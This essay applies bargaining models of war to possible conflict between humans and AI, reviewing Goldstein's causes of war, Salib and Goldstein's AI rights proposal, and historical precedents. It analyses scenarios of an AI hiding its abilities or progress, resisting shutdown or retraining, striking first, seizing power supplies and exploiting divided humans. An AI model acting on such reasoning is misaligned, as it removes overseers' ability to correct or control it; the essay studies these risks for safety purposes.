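Private information and shifting power carry over best, and neither requires a shortage.

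### Why Goldstein thinks war is likely

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) is the fullest attempt to apply Fearon's bargaining model to AI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as humans. He defines war as any large, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal. The AI side could be one system, many copies of one system, or an alliance of different systems. It would not need its own state, since it could fight something like a civil war, perhaps in a country with a weak government.

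Goldstein's worry is that the things that usually help human enemies reach a deal would be missing.

One of these is a shared idea of who would win, which would be hard for humans and AI to form. Developers score AI on tests such as multiple-choice exams, but nobody can convert those scores into a chance of winning a war. Engineers cannot read a system's plans from its internal workings, and systems often behave unexpectedly in new situations. There are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as viruses that kill people, would not work against software.

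Uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal, because two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore gives reasons to expect humans and AI to disagree about the odds. They may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may keep assuming that AI can only be a docile tool, and so overestimate their own chances. Both sides would also have reason to bluff, which is easier when the other side cannot check.

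He may overstate the problem on the human side. Developers can run copies of an AI through thousands of trials, which no government has ever been able to do with an enemy's army. This advantage shrinks if the AI can recognise a trial and hide its abilities.

### Humans as the declining side

The next cause of conflict Goldstein discusses is a rapid shift in power. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and compute, but they sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and they may increasingly do the research that improves them. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden shifts the most dangerous.

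The earlier example of two countries and an oil field shows what humans might do. Suppose humans and an AI are disputing resources worth 100 in the next few years and 900 after that. If humans try to shut the AI down now, they will succeed with probability 0.9, and the fight will leave each side 50 worse off. If they wait a few years, their probability of success will fall to 0.5.

Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 50 = 850 to humans. If they wait, the AI can let them have the whole 100 at first, but after that it will concede at most 0.5 × 900 + 50 = 500. Waiting is worth at most 600, so humans attack. As with the oil field, nobody could make the stronger side keep a promise to concede more later.

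Different assumptions change the result:

| Change to the example | Value to humans of attacking now | Most that waiting can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 600 |
| Humans' later chance falls only to 0.8 | 850 | 870 |
| All the resources are worth twice as much | 1,750 | 1,150 |
| The fight now would cost humans 350 | 550 | 600 |

Slower progress makes a deal possible, which is why Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI. Doubling the resources increases the advantage of attacking over keeping the peace, so abundance doesn't protect against conflict. The last row could describe an economy that depends so heavily on AI that shutting the AI down would be ruinous. Humans would then keep the peace, but would have only an even chance of winning any later fight.

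An AI that can make the same calculation has a reason to strike first, or to hide its progress until humans can no longer stop it. But the example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it treats humanity as a single player. A company or country that shut down its own AI would still face its rivals' systems, so it might hesitate to attack, and its AI would face less of a threat.

Some compromises would shift power between humans and an AI. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, and humans would become weaker if they let it improve itself a little. Finland faced the same difficulty over the islands that Stalin wanted in 1939.

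### Why such a war might have no limits

Goldstein's remaining cause explains how a war would escalate rather than why it would start. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without negotiating, by stopping at a line both can recognise, such as a coast, a river or the first use of nuclear weapons. He called such lines focal points. Most people asked to pick the same positive whole number without talking to one another will choose 1, and armies settle on a river for much the same reason.

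These limits tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose. Each government spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own. An AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might be inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing one another. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also adapts a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, imagining a published price list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. That proposal suggests the two sides are fairly similar, because an AI would also want to protect valuable things in known places.

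Goldstein's three causes of conflict do not include a shortage of resources. His argument would work just as well if resources were plentiful and the two sides wanted them used for different things, although he begins by describing two parties "vying for control of scarce resources". He also treats resources as a source of strength. The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?* quotes him as saying that conflict becomes rational once AI systems' "control over resources is large enough" for their chance of success to outweigh the advantage humans gain by designing them to be shut down.

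Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models don't apply to a vastly stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. This creates a tension in his argument, because the faster AI improves, the sooner his model stops applying. The model may describe only a short period, but what happens in that period could decide who is in control afterwards.

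### Paying for peace with legal rights

Goldstein has also proposed a remedy, together with the law professor Peter Salib. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that an AI is legally the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals match the company's only in part, the company will want to replace it with a better match. The AI will expect this and resist, and the government will side with the company. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

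| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For humans, an attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects to lose everything.

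Giving the AI a right not to be shut down would not reliably help either, because such a right benefits the AI only by making humans worse off. The AI would expect humans to withdraw the right once it harmed them too much. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time and use that time for its own goals.

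A court can enforce a contract between humans and an AI for one vaccine, but it could not enforce an AI's promise not to destroy humanity, because the court might not survive if the AI broke that promise. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each vaccine exchange gives each side a payoff of 3 and that the two sides can repeat it indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

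Peace is still not guaranteed. Each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack, so the two have to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while humans could still dominate AI. Giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to trade.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most research on wars between states also finds that trade makes them less likely, though Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The economist Saumitra Jha, who did the Indian research, traced the tolerance to each group providing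 services the other couldn't easily copy, which is the condition most in doubt for trade between humans and AI.

### Which resource is scarce matters for trade

Salib and Goldstein expect AI to become better than people at every task that has economic value, but they think the two could still trade because of comparative advantage. In their example, an AI's only goal is to find prime numbers. It could repair its own servers, but its chips would have to spend time controlling a repair robot instead of searching for primes, so it pays a person to do the repairs.

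Paying people works only if it does not use up the resource the AI most needs. An AI short of chips can pay people in food and electricity and keep the chips, but the arrangement fails if the AI is short of energy. Suppose a robot needs one unit of energy to repair a server and a human worker needs three to stay alive. The AI saves two units by using the robot, and it could gain more by taking the worker's energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

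Scarcity is therefore important to their proposal, but how important depends on which resource is scarce. They suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by inventing working fusion reactors. That would help only until waste heat became the limit.

### Objections to the proposal

The arithmetic depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000, so no number of exchanges would be enough. Exchanges that came very close together would ease this problem, because the discount from one to the next would be tiny.

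The model also has a fixed prize for winning a war, while the gains from trade continue forever. But an AI that captured the world's factories could keep running them, so it would be fairer to compare how much it could produce with people and without them. The result depends on how useful people remain.

A more practical worry is that rights would let an AI get rich and then use its wealth to become too strong to control. Salib and Goldstein agree that this could happen if the AI starts with moderate power, its rights let it gain more, and it gains so much that it no longer fears humans or needs to trade with them. They think rights would more often reduce the risk, because in their model an AI of moderate power would attack if it had no rights. But that conclusion depends on treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that other models are possible. If humans could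 safely keep control of such an AI, or refuse to build it, giving it rights would add a danger. The three conditions are also plausible, since companies are trying to build increasingly capable systems.

They would try to prevent this by attaching duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve themselves without supervision, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they might have to give regulators records of how they used their compute. They would also have no right to privacy or to copy themselves. These limits make sense for human safety. But Goldstein's other paper argues that an AI would especially want to improve itself, so the proposal leaves the dispute over self-improvement unsettled.

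The fishermen and farmers Elinor Ostrom studied could enforce their rules because they could see one another's boats and ditches. Regulators would have to monitor AI systems that make decisions far faster than people do and may reason in ways the regulators don't understand. A fine would deter an AI with property to lose, unless it expected to control the courts soon.

Some critics fear that AI rights would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances people's rights against public safety, and that fair procedures could allow a shutdown even if the AI had rights. This answers the legal objection well. A fair hearing might also reassure an AI that humans would not shut it down arbitrarily, but not an AI that expected to lose.

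*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the compute they need to exist. This could make scarcity worse, because if every copy of an AI had a right to compute, the AI could claim more by copying itself. The paper leaves how to count copies to public debate. Copying would also complicate Goldstein's suggestion that AI systems take part in democratic politics, because a system could multiply its votes by copying itself.

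### Wars between near-equals may be the wrong precedent

Most research on war concerns groups that can seriously hurt each other. An AI much stronger than humans might have less in common with those groups than with the settlers who took North America or loggers who clear a forest.

The settlers did bargain at first. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States signed far more treaties with Native American nations than it fought battles against them in each decade from 1790 to 1840. In the next three decades, it fought more battles than it signed treaties. The Independent Institute says the government had paid about $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century.

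These accounts draw on *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994), which connects the change to the rise of a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so buying it was often more attractive. Once there was a standing army, soldiers did the fighting and taxpayers paid for it. *The American Conservative* adds that the peoples of the Great Plains followed the bison, which made trade more difficult and their claims to land harder to enforce. The settlers' advance onto the Plains could therefore explain some of the change, and we can't tell from one country's history how much was due to the army.

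Counting treaties also makes the early period look fairer than it was. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the US government used its military strength to pay less for the land. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up Cherokee land in the south-east, without their national government's approval. In 1838 the army forced out about 16,000 Cherokee, and thousands died. In a count of treaties and battles, the 1835 treaty adds to the evidence of peaceful bargaining.

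This history fits the bargaining model, which predicts that the weaker side will get a worse deal as its power to resist declines. It is still a warning about AI, because an AI that could use machines to fight would suffer little in a war, much like settlers who had an army to fight for them.

In other ways humans are in a better position, because they own the computers, design the AI, and for now can cut off its power. But they could lose this advantage if they are divided. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and defeated the Aztecs with the help of many thousands of local allies, who had their own reasons for fighting. An AI could likewise gain strength by helping one group of people against another.

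### What humans did to other species

Orangutans on Borneo have lost much of their forest to logging and oil-palm plantations. The companies wanted timber and farmland, and mostly did not regard the orangutans as enemies. The orangutans had nothing to offer them and could do them little harm. Datasets of armed conflicts don't include this loss because it wasn't a war.

Other relationships between species support a more hopeful argument. People look after honeybees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but people usually swim somewhere else. Most people never think about plankton. These relationships, which biologists might call mutualism, avoidance and indifference, are far more common in nature than extermination. Supporters add that an AI able to destroy humanity would also be better at trading with us or keeping out of our way, so we have no reason to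 expect it to choose destruction more often.

Salib and Goldstein give another example of mutualism, the small fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to clean their teeth. Such cases show that a large difference in power does not always lead to violence. But the number of peaceful relationships is a poor guide to the risk. People leave most species alone because those species have nothing they want, so the relevant cases are those in which people wanted the land a species lived on. Counting peaceful relationships also leaves out the species that people have already wiped out. And people can cooperate with one species while harming a similar one, as when people who keep honeybees have ploughed up meadows that wild bees needed.

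A more capable AI would still find some choices more attractive than others. If it avoids humans, it has to give up the resources they are using, and that sacrifice grows with its own demand. Human indifference is safe for plankton as long as nobody wants their part of the sea, but it did not protect orangutans when people wanted the land their forests stood on.

The hopeful argument is more convincing about communication. People cannot hire ants to inspect pipes, partly because they cannot explain the job or agree on a price. Humans and AI can talk to each other, so they could find trades that no two species could. This makes the settlers a closer precedent than the loggers, although talking would not be enough if people had nothing the AI wanted.

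None of these precedents fits every stage of AI development. An AI that needs human workers and could lose a fight is much like a rival state. If it no longer needed people and they no longer threatened it, the settlers and then the loggers would be closer comparisons. That change could happen without any new shortage.

### What this means for the three routes to harm

The evidence about human groups gives less reason to fear that an AI would seize the resources people use while it still depends on them. Seizing resources is hard, profiting from them afterwards is harder, and both sides can usually gain from a deal. This does not apply to an AI that could run the whole supply chain by itself. The settlers' history suggests that a side with so little to lose will pay less for resources and seize more of them.

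The same research gives more reason to fear that an AI would disable people who could interfere with it. States have attacked rivals because they distrusted a future balance of power, and the causes Goldstein identifies could worsen that distrust between humans and AI. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Human history makes this worry reasonable and suggests that humans might strike first, but it cannot show that an AI would have goals it would fight for.

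Research on war is almost irrelevant to the threat of an AI that ruins human habitat as a side effect. Orangutan habitat loss shows that a stronger species can do this without hostility. The history of pollution may be more useful human evidence. Governments have often reduced pollution when the people it harmed could vote, protest or sue. Those remedies would work against an AI only while human governments could still make it obey.
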